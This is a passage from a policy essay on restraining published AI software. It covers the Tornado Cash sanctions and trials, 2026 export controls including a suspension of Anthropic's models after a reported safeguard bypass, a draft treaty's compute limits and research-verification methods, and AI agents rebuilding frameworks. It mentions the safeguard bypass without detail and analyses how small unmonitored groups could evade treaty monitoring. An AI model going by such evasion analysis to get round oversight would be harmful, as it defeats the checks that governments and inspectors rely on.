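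EFF welcomed this but pointed out that the clarification covered only the existing code, and left unclear whether a programmer could develop it further, or reuse parts of it in another mixer, without risking prosecution. The sanctions had kept the project's official code off GitHub for about a month. After that they did not affect archives or mirrors, but anyone thinking of maintaining a fork had reason to worry.

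### How far use fell

Every Ethereum transaction is public, so economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere had unusually good data. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) compared weekly activity in the four main ETH pools before and after the announcement, from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
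| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |

The fall was immediate and lasted to the end of the period. Bitquery, a data company that examined all 19 of the Ethereum pools, likewise found that nine in ten deposits stopped within two months. The fall can't be attributed entirely to Americans obeying the law, because an Ethereum address doesn't reveal its user's nationality. The contracts still worked as before, but the project's main websites went offline, so users lost the easy way to reach them, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving Tornado Cash.

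After a rush of withdrawals, however, people who stayed left their deposits in for longer, and the average balance in three of the four pools ended up higher than before the sanctions. The exception was the pool for deposits of 100 ETH, which held most of the money. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool, though a weaker one because fewer people were using it.

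They also looked at the companies, called builders, that assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks, the batches the network records. If every builder left out Tornado Cash transactions, nobody could use the pools, however many copies of the code existed. Many builders included them at first, but in August 2023 a trial court ruled that OFAC could sanction smart contracts, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped. By making the law clearer, the ruling brought a system designed to have no point of control close to having one. For the rest of the year, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the large builders went through one company, Titan.

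### The appeal ruling and the end of the sanctions

Six users of Tornado Cash had sued the Treasury. They lost in the trial court on every ground, including free speech, and appealed only on whether OFAC had exceeded its authority. On 26 November 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that it had.

The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody can keep others out of the unchangeable pools, not even the people who wrote them, so the judges concluded that the pools are not property. They added that the sanctions did not even stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The court was interpreting the statute and did not rule on whether code is speech. It said that Congress might update the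 law, and a new statute that named software directly would avoid the problem.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list, ending sanctions that had lasted a little over 31 months. It cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). The Treasury then told the trial court that the dispute was moot (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025).

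Researchers disagree about how fully use of Tornado Cash recovered. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which covers three blockchains soon after the delisting, found only a partial recovery. Bitquery later found deposits 6.2 percent above their old peak, but a third fewer depositors. A few large users may account for much of the rise in deposits. Tornado Cash received about $57 million on 23 July 2026, its busiest day of the year to that point, and one hacker sent $44 million of that in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

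Other users had moved elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* concludes that the sanctions did not end demand for privacy tools. According to NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*, the study found that Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of suspect addresses, handled 71 percent of mixer volume and Tornado Cash about 25 percent. The study also concluded that the sanctions had mainly driven out ordinary people who wanted privacy, not criminals.

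### The prosecutions

Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the delisting did not end the criminal cases against the developers or lift the separate sanctions on one of the three founders.

Pertsev's case came first. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for laundering money by developing and maintaining Tornado Cash, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, which has no date yet but may be heard in 2027. In *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), published by the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for such software, his lawyer asks whether developers should be responsible forever for what strangers do with programs they can no longer change.

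US prosecutors charged Tornado Cash founders Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. They accused Storm of more than publishing code. They argued that he had run a business, paid for its infrastructure, promoted it and continued to do so while knowing that hackers were using it, and that the founders had made more than $12 million, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Storm's lawyers replied that he never held users' money and could not control the pools.

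On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, which together carry up to 40 years. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges, according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). In August 2026 the judge set the retrial for 26 April 2027 but had not yet ruled on Storm's request, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

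If the conviction stands, it will probably worry developers who run a service or earn fees from it more than those who only publish code, such as PyTorch contributors. But few programmers would want to stand trial to find out whether their work is legal, and Storm's case has already lasted more than three years.

### What follows for published code

The case that nobody can recall published code is strong. PGP had been spreading for 20 months before officials acted, and Tornado Cash for about three years. An order binds only the people a government can reach, and one surviving copy anywhere is enough to publish the program again. When the American rules forbade one form of export, PGP's supporters used another. PyTorch has already been public for longer than either program had been when officials acted.

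That argument is convincing about the code's continued existence, but it relies on two cases in which the government hardly tried to remove the code. The export rules allowed Americans to keep PGP and share it at home. OFAC said within five weeks that copying Tornado Cash was legal. Neither case is evidence of what would happen if holding a program became a crime, or if officials systematically pursued hosts, mirrors and archives.

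The evidence suggests, however, that the restrictions did limit use. Netscape shipped weak encryption for years, and exchanges and block builders dropped Tornado Cash even though the code still worked. Hackers, who were already breaking the law, kept using it. Such controls are usually criticized for burdening the people who cause the least trouble, but this pattern might be closer to what a regime for restraining AI needs. The companies that train the most advanced models are far more like Netscape than the Lazarus Group, and they can't train those models on a home computer, which was all that PGP needed.

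Both controls were also largely American, so developers could work lawfully elsewhere. The Netherlands prosecuted Pertsev but did not ban the code. In 1996 more than thirty countries, including Russia but not China, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate their export controls, which covered encryption. Most of them let people export free published software anywhere, so volunteers in Europe could scan PGP's books and post the result. A treaty between the United States, China and the European Union that covered AI software would leave developers far fewer places to go, though some would remain.

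The United States reversed both controls. The reversals, and the courts' part in them, suggest that democracies find it hard to keep restrictions on published code, but the reasons for them might not apply to a treaty. American companies fought the encryption rules because foreign rivals were free of them, and that complaint would be weaker if the rules bound the rivals too. The Tornado Cash sanctions failed in court because of the wording of a statute written before such software existed. I would not expect a law drafted for AI software to have the same gap, though it might well have others.

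A long ban would also do lasting damage to AI software, even if governments later lifted it. Ethereum still runs Tornado Cash's 2020 pools unchanged, so users could return to them when the sanctions ended after 31 months. A copy of PyTorch that nobody had dared to maintain for that long would have become less compatible with current hardware and software.

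## Export rules of 2026 and a draft treaty: how they treat published software

Congress wrote the laws applied to PGP and Tornado Cash before either program existed. In 2026 governments targeted AI directly. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. China then proposed new limits on exports of AI technology, and in November the United States tightened its controls on chips and remote computing. Researchers had already drafted a treaty that would go much further and stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

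To compare these measures, suppose a dozen engineers want to train models. They have saved PyTorch, Megatron-LM and Nvidia's driver and libraries on a disk, and they own 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### The American exemption for published software

The Export Administration Regulations apply to most goods, software and technical information that leave the United States, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of one section as of August 2026, excludes unclassified software from these rules once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the software on a public website is enough, as is placing it in an open library or handing out copies at a conference that anyone interested can attend.

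The section names no AI software, but PyTorch and Megatron-LM very probably qualify, because anyone can download them and their licences allow redistribution. If the engineers are American, they could therefore post their copies online or mail them to a colleague in Beijing without an export licence, though other laws, such as sanctions, would still apply.

The Nvidia software on the same disk is a harder case because Nvidia's agreement limits what users may pass on. CUDA therefore probably doesn't count as published, even though public mirrors carry parts of it. Any improvements to Megatron-LM that the engineers have kept private probably don't count either. Exporting either may still be legal, because much of the software covered by the regulations needs no licence for most destinations, but the engineers would have to check.

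The exemption has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets further conditions, a rule left over from the controls that PGP faced. The other exception, which the Commerce Department added in January 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if they have already been posted on the internet.

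The department created the gun exception by amending a regulation, so it could try to add a similar paragraph for AI training software without waiting for Congress. It would face the free-speech objections that encryption programmers raised in the 1990s. Such a paragraph would put pressure on GitHub and the PyTorch Foundation, since foreigners can download whatever they post. It would not stop the engineers from running their own copy, because export rules do not govern domestic use.

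The engineers would still have to be careful about showing unpublished source code to foreign colleagues, because releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition leaves out compiled code. None of this affects PyTorch, whose source code is public. But if the engineers needed a licence to send China their private changes to Megatron-LM, they would also need one to show that source code to a Chinese colleague in their own office, though probably not to give her a compiled version.

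### The June order against Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

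The shutdown was quick because Anthropic had never released the models' weights. Customers send prompts to a server and receive answers, and the company can cut off that access at any time. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to DW.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process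 set out in law.

The department used the same kind of letter that had cut China off from chip-design software in 2025. Harvard Law Review doubts that the department had the authority this time. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied worldwide. The letter also treated using a model as receiving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. Customers of Fable 5 never see its weights or source code.

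The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations leave compiled programs out of the definition of a deemed export, even though people can, with a lot of work, recover source code from them. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

The order had defenders. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model, with both civilian and military uses, is the kind of capability they exist to govern. That is right about the model but does not settle whether an answer from the model counts as an export of the model.

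Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order did little for security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, stayed available throughout. Cody adds that controls work on chips but not on a trained model, which is a file that anyone can send abroad in seconds. This second argument does not fit Fable 5, because its file never left Anthropic's control and the order made the model unavailable worldwide within hours. The argument fits published software much better.

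The engineers would have noticed the June order only if they had been using Fable 5 to help write their code. PyTorch starts without authorization from a server, so no letter could have disabled their copy. The Commerce Department could send Nvidia a letter about future versions of CUDA. A letter to the PyTorch Foundation would be harder to defend, because such a letter can add a licence requirement only to items already subject to the regulations, and published software is not. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic itself might have used the exemption for published software. That defence would be strong for PyTorch but seems weak for a model whose weights were secret.

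### The November rule on chips and remote computing

In November the government went back to controlling hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule due to be published and take effect on 19 November, closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies already needed an American licence to receive advanced AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country.

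Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country on a US list that includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it simply by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

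The bureau now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that build data centres there are exempt if they report to the government. The public can comment for 60 days, but the rule applies in the meantime.

None of the measures in the rule's summary restricts training software. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. That rule would have created an export control category for model weights, which are close to software.

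The November rule changes nothing for engineers in Ohio. Engineers at a company in Shenzhen can still use PyTorch and Megatron-LM lawfully under American rules, and they can get new versions from a Chinese mirror. They would have needed a licence to import the 16 H100s. To train a model too large for those chips, they would have to rent computing power, and a Malaysian data centre that wants to keep buying American chips now has to find out who owns its customers. They could probably rent a small amount without anyone applying for a licence.

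In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The US government seems to have accepted the same point for the software layer.

### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) ("Commerce ministry explains revision of export technology catalogue") describes a draft revision that the commerce and science ministries published for public comment on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. For example, the ban would apply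 to AI methods for generating malicious code, and the restrictions to AI-assisted searches for security flaws. As a temporary measure, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies.

China's ministries propose to exempt from the controls any technology already made public through open-sourcing or an academic paper. A company that wants to open-source a restricted AI technology for the first time would need a licence, but would get one automatically, more or less on filing. The American exemption requires no filing. China's approach would let officials see each planned release of a restricted technology, and they could later stop such releases simply by making the licences harder to get.

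The two governments also disagree about what an export is. China's commerce ministry says the catalogue would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's own machines abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through an online service, as Anthropic's customers use Fable 5. The American order in June treated online access as an export.

Chinese engineers holding the offline copy could keep it, use it and send it abroad, because PyTorch, Megatron-LM and Baidu's version of Megatron-LM are all public. If the engineers invented a better way of running a large cluster, selling it privately to a foreign company might require a licence that officials could refuse, while publishing it would probably require only the automatic licence. In both countries, then, it is easier to publish AI software than to supply it to a single foreign customer, even though the rules are meant to protect a national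 advantage. Both governments have reasons to accept this, because their companies depend on open-source software and want others to build on theirs.

### A draft treaty

Export rules try to keep technology from rivals, but companies at home can go on developing it. A restraint regime would have to stop those companies too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in fifteen articles what a treaty to do this might require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would carry out inspections and adjust the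 treaty's limits.

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Developers could freely carry out runs of up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their training code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, which would rule out a run as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. The ceiling would be 10²³ for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect.

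These limits would mean little if people could train on chips that nobody was watching. Any group of linked or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would therefore have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few private people own that many. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and they assume that a real training run achieves half of that:

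10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

A run of 10²⁴ operations takes a hundred times as long, about two years. The draft's appendix gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes, with estimates of how soon after the treaty began the authorities could find and register clusters of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
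|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would register clusters of each size shortly before their owners could finish an illegal run, except for the very largest, which satellites and power records would reveal at once. This design is sensible but leaves little room for delay. It also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

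### What the treaty would require of published software

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles mentions software that is already public. The closest provision concerns published weights. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already on the internet, but that governments can stop people from changing them much, and that the limit of 10²³ operations is meant to do this. They seem to take the same view of software. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft says that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons, so the treaty would work mainly through hardware.

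Article VIII would restrict research and could also restrict some software. It covers improvements that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods of training across scattered machines that would let developers avoid monitored sites. Countries could not allow anyone to host, teach or publish this research, or to provide "controlled tools", a term the draft does not define.

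The article probably doesn't cover existing versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM, because it is about advances. Megatron-LM does spread training over thousands of chips, but it is built for chips in a single data centre, where inspectors could find them. In future versions of Megatron-LM, programmers could presumably still fix bugs and security flaws, but a new method that halved the cost of training would be restricted, and GitHub could be in breach for hosting it. Contributors would often not know in advance whether a change was restricted, and the technical body could change the limits at short notice.

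Scher and colleagues defend the research restrictions, which they call "normally a bad idea", with a calculation. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. After four years at that rate, a developer would need 81 times fewer operations:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²².

The 16 unmonitored chips could do that in nine days. If research continued, the treaty would have to limit smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including home computers. So the treaty can leave old training software in circulation only if it also stops the methods from improving.

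The treaty would freeze research, and Article VIII would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so software would go out of date more slowly. An offline copy of PyTorch would probably stay useful for longer under the treaty than without it.

### How inspectors would check research

Monitoring chips is fairly well understood, but checking that nobody is doing forbidden research is much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve are for watching organisations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI, and five are for checking what monitored chips are doing. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

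At declared organisations, an AI system could read all the code and report only violations, so that inspectors would not learn trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the AI had reviewed everything and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it. Staff might also have to submit results for approval before publication. Scher notes that some computer science research now happens semi-publicly, in open code repositories, and that this would have to change for high-risk work. Some development of PyTorch and Megatron-LM could then move out of public view, although inspectors might find an open repository easier to monitor than a closed one.

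Inspectors could also review the code of every large run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could develop a new method on its own machines, but it would expose itself by using it on a large cluster. Under the draft treaty, runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. Megatron-LM's methods for dividing a model among chips would need to be on that list, and they probably would be, since they are old and well known.

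Scher treats published knowledge as impossible to withdraw. The proposal to stop the spread of algorithms would have AI companies guard methods that are still secret, but it would not withdraw anything already public. Outsiders would learn only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the leaders. Another proposal would let chips run only approved models. It resembles the digital locks on films and music, which Scher admits have a poor record.

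The evidence most awkward for the treaty comes from a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which Scher cites. Barnett estimated that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100s or their equivalent. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and the draft treaty would let anyone keep clusters twice that size without monitoring.

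That is not a fatal problem, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Researchers need much bigger clusters to learn which of their ideas are worth using, and those clusters are easier to find. Small tests can also mislead because some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales.

Scher also expects the law itself to deter much of this research. If the research became a crime, most companies and investors would leave the field and most researchers would obey, so effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and the paper gives no calculation behind it. If progress slowed in proportion, a decade of forbidden research at 10 percent of the earlier effort would yield about as much improvement as one year does now, roughly threefold. The 16 chips could then do in two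 years what would now take them about six, which would be a tolerable weakening of the treaty. Progress might slow less than that, though, because the researchers who carried on could be unusually able or have a government behind them.

### The engineers under the treaty

With exactly 16 H100s, the engineers would be just within the limit and could keep the chips in their own office. The articles don't clearly forbid them from keeping their copies of PyTorch and Megatron-LM. They could train any model for about a week at a time, using existing methods, without telling anyone.

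The engineers would need approval on the eighth day of a single run, and they might be tempted to continue without it. A more serious temptation would be to train a strong published model further, which would pass the limit of 10²³ operations after about 73 days. Satellites would not detect this, because 16 H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 American homes. Sales records might show that the engineers had bought the chips, but owning them would be legal. Foreign governments could demand at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, and would be unlikely to use one on an office with two or three server cabinets.

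If such a group were caught, it would be because someone informed on it. A dozen people would know, and each could report the others. The draft treaty would protect informers and offer asylum to them and their families, and Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects. The risk of prison would probably deter most such groups.

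Limits on hardware, not software, would keep the engineers from competing with the leading AI companies. Adding a seventeenth chip would make their cluster illegal, as would a fast connection to a friendly group's cluster in another city. An illegal training run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years on their own chips and produce a model less capable than many that people could already download.

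Engineers in a country outside the treaty could write and publish whatever software they wanted. Members would refuse to sell that country AI chips and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks or air strikes on a project to build superintelligence. These measures all target chips and buildings. An attack might destroy the engineers' own copy of their software, but other people would have copies of anything already published.

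### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the benefits of better AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater danger of tyranny, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of between one and ten people. Scher warns that several of the 28 methods could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research. This is a strong reason to prefer the treaty's emphasis on chips. Inspecting data centres intrudes on a few companies, whereas searching for copies of PyTorch would reach students, hobbyists and universities everywhere.

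Scher and colleagues also cite the encryption controls of the 1990s as a precedent for restricting research. PGP spread freely despite those controls, so they are a weak argument for new restrictions. Scher and colleagues do say that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

A newer difficulty is that AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much on their own. A year later Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all, by the time any treaty took effect. A group could then save a capable model alongside PyTorch and have it write the code and plan the experiments. The group would need few people, so there would be fewer to inform on it.

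The draft lets the technical body lower the limit of 16 H100s, possibly to 8, if it proves too high. Barnett estimates that a limit of 8 would still allow about half of the kind of experiments that produced today's methods.

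## Rebuilding a framework from scratch

The engineers with 16 H100s had PyTorch on a disk. Suppose instead that a restraint regime had destroyed every copy of the frameworks and training libraries, including private and archived ones. The United States never attempted anything like this with PGP or Tornado Cash. Researchers would still have their papers and textbooks, thousands of people would remember how the software worked, and AI systems could write much of a replacement. The length of the setback would depend on how much of a framework people could rewrite from that knowledge and how much of it exists only in the code.

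Suppose also that general-purpose software survives, such as Python and compilers, and that Nvidia still supplies CUDA.

### How reverse-mode differentiation works

The core of a framework is reverse-mode differentiation, the method that finds the gradients. For example, suppose a model has one weight *w*, which multiplies an input *x*. The right answer is *t*, and the loss, which measures the model's error, is L = (w × x − t)². With w = 2, x = 3 and t = 5, the program runs forwards through three steps and keeps the result of each. Then it works backwards from the loss, multiplying by each step's rate of change.

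| Step | Forward result | The step's own rate of change | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = w × x | 6 | dy/dw = x = 3 | dL/dw = 2 × 3 = 6 |
| e = y − t | 1 | de/dy = 1 | dL/dy = 2 × 1 = 2 |
| L = e² | 1 | dL/de = 2e = 2 | dL/de = 2 |

The last column runs from bottom to top. The loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to *w* is 6, so a tiny increase in *w* raises the loss about six times as much. Increasing *w* from 2 to 2.01, for example, raises the loss from 1 to (6.03 − 5)² = 1.0609, or 6.09 per unit of *w*. A smaller increase would give a figure closer to 6. Because the gradient is positive, training lowers the weight. If the program subtracts a hundredth of the gradient, *w* becomes 1.94 and the loss falls to about 0.67.

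A programmer could find every gradient by nudging, but each weight would need its own forward run. A model with 175 billion weights would need 175 billion runs for a single training step. Reverse mode finds all the gradients in one backward pass, which takes only a few times as long as the forward run. The saving has a price in memory, because the program must keep the forward results until the backward pass uses them. (In the example it needs x = 3 again at the very end.)

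Real models also use the same number in several places. If the loss above had a second term, w², the weight would affect the loss by two routes, and its gradient would be the sum of the two contributions, 6 + 4 = 10. A framework therefore has to add up every contribution to a gradient before passing the total further back. It usually keeps track by counting how many contributions each step has yet to receive.

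A framework defines a forward rule and a backward rule for each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A language model needs only a few dozen kinds of operation. Textbooks cover all of this, and a good student could write a working version in a weekend.

### Small complete trainers

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for his teaching, came close to the minimum with a single 200-line Python file that trains a small language model and then runs it, without a framework or outside libraries. Karpathy says in *microgpt* that everything beyond the full algorithm "is just efficiency", and that the file contains all of that algorithm: the data, the code that turns text into numbers, reverse-mode differentiation, a network similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and the loop that adjusts the weights.

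The model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 names. After about a minute of training on a laptop, it produces plausible new names. Its loss falls from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 27 symbols (the alphabet and an end marker), to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 11.

The efficiency is the difficult part. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, points out that production systems have hundreds of billions of weights and calculate with whole tables of numbers on GPUs. Karpathy's file handles one number at a time. Python performs something like ten million simple operations a second on one processor core, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take

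10²⁴ ÷ 10⁷ = 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years.

A single H100 with good software needs about 32 years for the same run.

Karpathy's nanochat is a more practical tool for training a model. Willison (2025) describes about 8,000 lines of code that cover everything from preparing text to a chat page in the browser. Four hours of training on eight rented H100s, at about $24 an hour for all eight, produced a model that could hold a simple conversation, and 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. According to its README, training a GPT-2-grade model now takes two hours and costs about $48, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019.

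nanochat uses PyTorch, so it would stop working if frameworks disappeared. It does show how little of the work is specific to one model. Its users would have to recreate only the PyTorch operations that its 8,000 lines call, and make them run fast on a GPU.

### VibeTensor

Nvidia has tested whether AI can write that missing layer. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that AI coding agents wrote in about two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes or run the tests. The agents took one limited task at a time, wrote and compiled the code, and tested that part before running broader tests. They kept a change only if it passed, and other agents reviewed the code.

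VibeTensor works much like PyTorch. It has its own code for storing tables of numbers, running reverse-mode differentiation and managing the GPU's memory, and programmers use it through Python commands modelled on PyTorch's. It still needs CUDA, even to compile. The release has about 202,000 lines, excluding blank lines and third-party code. The C++ and CUDA core has about 64,000 lines, the tests about 54,000, and a collection of fast GPU routines about 56,000.

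The agents relied heavily on differential checks, in which they ran the same operation in VibeTensor and in PyTorch and compared the answers. One comparison led them to a routine that used a base-2 logarithm where the formula needed a natural one. Other faults got past tests of single operations. In one case, training went well for many steps and then the loss shot up, because the program was adding gradients into memory that still held old data. The agents fixed the bug and added a test that runs many steps in a row.

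Xu and colleagues then trained three small models in both frameworks. The loss fell in much the same way in each, but VibeTensor took longer:

| Training task | Slower than PyTorch on H100 | Slower than PyTorch on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing sequences | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Recognising small images | 5.8 times | 6.2 times |
| Imitating Shakespeare | 5.8 times | 4.0 times |

Much of the delay comes from a design whose parts are each reasonable but which is slow as a whole, which Xu and colleagues call the "Frankenstein" effect. For example, a lock that prevents some errors allows only one backward pass at a time in the whole program, which can leave the GPU waiting for work. Several individual GPU routines were faster than PyTorch's. One version of the attention step, which is central to language models, ran 1.54 times as fast in a typical training set-up, although it was slower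 on small batches.

Testing on small models probably makes VibeTensor look worse than testing on large ones would, since a large model keeps the GPU busy for longer per instruction. But nobody has shown that it can train a large model. Xu and colleagues tested it on at most four GPUs, which together processed 1.7 times as much data per second as a single GPU. They warn against using it for real products.

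VibeTensor is therefore good evidence that a few people with AI agents can build a working framework in a couple of months, but weaker evidence that a framework could be rebuilt after a total loss. The agents could check their work against PyTorch, and most of the fast routines ran inside PyTorch during testing. The agents' underlying models had also almost certainly been trained on PyTorch's source code.

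### Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

Two larger projects of 2026 had even more to check against. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He and his team work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in showing the company's AI at its best. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he moved 535,496 lines in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5:

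1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write the rules down.
2. He tried the method on three files, then set it loose on all 1,448.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, looked for faults in each piece of code and did not see the author's reasoning.
4. The agents fixed the errors that the compiler reported, of which there were about 1,600 according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
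5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

Early on, some of the agents ran Git commands that interfered with other agents' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

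GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the lead engineer's account. The migration produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks and cost about $120,000 in AI use. Colleagues built the connections to other programs and reviewed the work, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, though the headlines credited one engineer.

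The agents replaced one component at a time, in 128 sets of changes, and the team published 135 releases during the work. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) adds that GitHub's existing tests ran against the new code throughout. Toub thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

### What the old program contributed

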